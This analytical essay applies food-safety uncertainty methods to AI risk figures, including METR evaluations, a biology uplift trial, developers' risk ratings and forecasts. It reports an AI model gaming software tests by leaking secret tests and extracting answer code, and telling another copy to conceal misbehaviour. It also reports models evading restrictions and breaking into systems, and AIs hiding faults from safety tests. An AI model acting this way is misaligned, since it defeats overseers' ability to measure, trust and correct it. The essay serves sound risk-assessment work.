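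SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked a broad question tend to imagine different scenarios without realising it. They also cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which dividing a question into parts produced better judgements. A single figure for total damage also wouldn't show which step to defend. But the researchers admit they don't know whether the better answers to narrow questions make up for what is lost by combining those answers as if they were independent.

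The critics reply that if experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI has decided that for them by choosing the model. This criticism is fair, at least when the experts have the same scenario in mind.

SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare them, but has so far lacked the time and money. EFSA's procedure already combines them, because its assessors must adjust a calculated result for everything the calculation left out. SaferAI's six steps end with the simulation, but SaferAI could add a seventh in which it shows the nine ransomware experts the calculated damage, lists what the model omits, and asks each expert privately for a revised range. That would take far less time than the 50 estimates they have already given.

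## Uncertainty in AI evaluations, safety ratings and forecasts

SaferAI's models use test scores and expert estimates as inputs, so errors in them carry through to the result. Officials and journalists also read test scores, developers' risk ratings and forecasts directly, usually without a risk model. An EFSA assessor would ask what exactly each number measures, what its interval leaves out and which assumptions it depends on.

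### One test, three scores

The non-profit METR (2026) gives AI systems software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours. It calculates each system's "time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score the cheating, and the choice greatly changed the result.

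| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that Sol makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if METR counts it as success, and 50% (three out of six) if METR discards the four attempts.

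The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty that remains after choosing the first rule. The other two estimates lie outside it, and the highest of the three is at least 24 times the lowest. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would reasonably think the true figure was almost certainly below 40 hours.

The test also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. With so few, changing how one task is scored affects the result a lot, and discarding attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks.

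Rankings also depend on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Under either of the other rules, Sol might rank far above both.

Under EFSA's procedure, assessors would first treat this as an ambiguous question, like the "worst case" in the melamine request. A company that wants to leave Sol alone with a week of programming work cares only about honest solutions. An official worried about hacking should probably count some of the cheating as evidence of ability, since finding a hole in the testing software is a kind of hacking. An average of the three figures would not answer the company's question or the official's.

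Suppose the assessors choose honest ability. The usual rule then assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, which is probably too pessimistic. Experts could read the transcripts and judge how many of those tasks it would have solved anyway. In the invented example, if the answer is one of the four, the success rate is 40%. The assessors would recalculate the horizon with a range for that number and report something like this (the figures are again invented):

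*Central estimate of the time horizon by permitted means: 20 hours. We are 90% certain that it is between 6 and 150 hours. Most of the uncertainty comes from attempts on which the model cheated.*

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It also did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Drawing these overall conclusions is close to the last stage of an EFSA analysis, but METR gave no probability, so a reader can't tell whether "we do not believe" means a 20% chance of being wrong or a 1% chance.

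OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation and could legally have blocked conclusions that used confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Novices in a laboratory

A time horizon doesn't show whether a model would help someone do harm. For biology, the most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

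The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference, let alone that it reduced success. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

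After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%, which is "likely" on EFSA's scale. The trial's result can therefore accurately be reported as either "no significant effect" or "AI probably helps". The second is more useful to an official, although it depends on a model chosen after the fact. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, even though few finished.

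Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. They overestimated both rates. Expert estimates of AI uplift have rarely been compared with an outcome, and this comparison is a reason for caution about the uplift estimates in misuse risk models. However, it is only one trial, and its interval barely includes the effect they predicted.

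The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the trial's last weeks. Newer models are more capable, and people are getting better at using them, so the uplift could well be larger today. But participants were held back partly by a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

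On-screen tests show a much bigger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, so this result can't replace a laboratory trial of newer models.

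An assessor could adjust the old trial's result for newer models, much as EFSA's pesticide experts adjusted their simulation. Suppose experts judge that newer models multiply the uplift by 1.5, and are 95% certain that the multiplier is between 0.75 and 3. If the two uncertainties are independent, the uplift on a typical task becomes about 2.1, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 5. This range is wide, but it would be more misleading to quote the old trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 as if it applied to a model released in 2026. A new trial could then test whether the experts' multiplier was accurate.

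### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

Developers mostly state their conclusions from evidence like this in words. Anthropic has rated the risk that its models cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions at least six times in a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used nearly the same words. In April, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in July its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 called it "very low" without a qualifier. The rating rose to "low" in August and stayed there in September.

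The summaries of the February report and the July system card attach no probability to these words. A reader might take "very low" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. The April rating kept the same label even though the risk had risen, so the label did not reflect the increase. Risk matrices lose information in the same way when they put very different hazards in one cell.

Other parts of the rating are also loosely defined. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, without a legal threshold such as California's 50 deaths. Its example of a "very large" increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe is a relative increase of 50% or more, which readers can't convert into a probability without knowing the starting likelihood. The February report also distinguishes between the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause and the risk if the whole industry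 behaved as Anthropic does. These can differ greatly, and "low" alone doesn't show which one Anthropic means.

Anthropic explained its reasons in July, arguing that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an earlier model it had already rated "very low", and that tests had found no worrying new behaviour. Monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions or reach services without permission in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, apparently to finish a user's task. This figure measures how often minor misbehaviour occurs, and by itself is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

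Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August change followed incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic attributed the "low" rating to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents.

Greater uncertainty can justify a higher risk estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 0.35%. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the chance rises to about 1.1%, even though nobody has found a more dangerous model.

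A developer might also choose a higher rating out of caution, which is a value judgement and does not change the probability. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the reasoning in the August report led to "very low", but the rating was set at "low" out of caution. If so, the rating combines a probability estimate with a margin of caution, and a numerical probability would have kept them separate.

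thezvi makes two stronger objections. The August report rates one component of the risk, misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Much of the argument also rests on a single claim, that the models are bad at hiding what they do. If that claim is false, several others fail with it. Someone who treated those claims as independent safeguards would repeat the mistake of assuming that two backup pumps never fail for the same reason.

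Ratings also depend on safeguards working as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August document disclosed an eleven-month gap in those filters. The gap may have added little risk because it affected contractors rather than the public, but any rating that counted the filters as active everywhere was based on a false assumption.

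Outside reviewers can identify a poorly supported rating even when it isn't numerical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Because colleagues use the same tools and talk to each other every day, their answers provide much less evidence than 16 independent opinions would.

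OpenAI's wording in August 2026 conveyed even less. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical level of hacking ability. As a statement of likelihood, the phrase has the same problem as "cannot be excluded".

The phrase makes more sense as a trigger for action. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Such a rule is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm, but it can be checked only if it includes a number, for instance "we apply the controls if the probability exceeds 5%". Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the August phrase meant 10% or 90%.

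### Forecasts of general AI and of extinction

Forecasters give numbers, but other people tend to leave out the conditions attached when they repeat the numbers. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

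Both dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. A forecaster who held both median views would put the probability of general AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. For that forecaster, general AI becomes more likely than not only after 2050, so "Experts expect general AI by 2050" is wrong on these figures.

The definition is also demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did so in all but a few occupations would change the economy but would not meet the definition. One person may predict general AI in 2032 and another in 2050 even if they agree completely about what computers will be able to do in 2032.

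Estimates of the probability of extinction differ far more. Lohn cites a study in which a group "concerned" about AI put it at 25% by 2100 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. In another study, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A combined estimate also depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 25% and 0.1% is about 12.6%, while the geometric average, which works on a logarithmic scale, is 1.6%.

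Some of the gap could come from definitions. Lohn describes the study's outcome as "existential catastrophe" in one place and "extinction" in another, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe without being extinction. Forecasters can easily test for this by agreeing on exact wording and answering again. Still, wording seems unlikely to explain a factor of 250 between groups in one study.

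Breaking the question into steps helps to locate the rest. The figures below are invented to match the two totals.

| Step | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to cause extinction exists by 2100 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| It pursues dangerous goals, if it exists | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| People fail to stop it, if it does | 55% | 4% | 14 |
| All three | 25% | 0.1% | About 250 |

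In this example, the two sides nearly agree on how capable AI will become, so more data on test scores wouldn't narrow their disagreement. Evidence about whether AI develops dangerous goals, and whether people notice in time, would be much more useful.

New evidence might still leave the concerned group and the sceptics far apart. Suppose researchers find something ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the concerned group should raise its probability of catastrophe from 25% to 77%, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%. The remaining gap reflects their different starting judgements, which come from views about history, technology and human institutions that no single experiment will settle.

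Lohn would also ask forecasters about the evidence behind their estimates. One forecaster might say 25% because they have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe and the rest away from it. Another might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.001, a plausibility of 0.997 and the same best guess of 25%. The second forecaster should change their mind much more quickly as evidence comes in.

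### Why the methods may transfer poorly

It is difficult to list everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose system. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can also fail in ways that hide the error. Analysts may then miss a kind of failure even after it has happened.

Lohn objects that officials can learn little about the world from frequencies measured in tests. He mentions one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Neither figure is the probability of a real deception or a real war. Those probabilities depend on how people would use the models and how far they would defer to them, and there is hardly any data on either.

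These are good reasons to distrust a precise total, but they are weaker objections to the rest of EFSA's procedure, because assessors can ask what a number measures and what assumptions it depends on without data on past accidents. Asking those questions was enough to find the problem with METR's interval and the missing condition in "general AI by 2050".

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had sometimes told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found it reassuring that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggests that testers would also catch worse ones. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults.

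Passing a safety test can make it more likely that a model is hiding serious faults. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has serious faults and hides them. Such a model passes its tests 95% of the time, while an ordinary model, whose flaws are visible, passes 60% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it is hiding faults rises from 5% to 7.7%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.7%.

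How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often a dishonest model would pass the test. Assessors can estimate how often a toxicity test misses harmful chemicals by trying it on chemicals already known to be harmful. To make the same estimate for AI, they would have to know whether training had made models behave better or only hide bad behaviour better. METR considers this impossible to establish through ordinary testing before release, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
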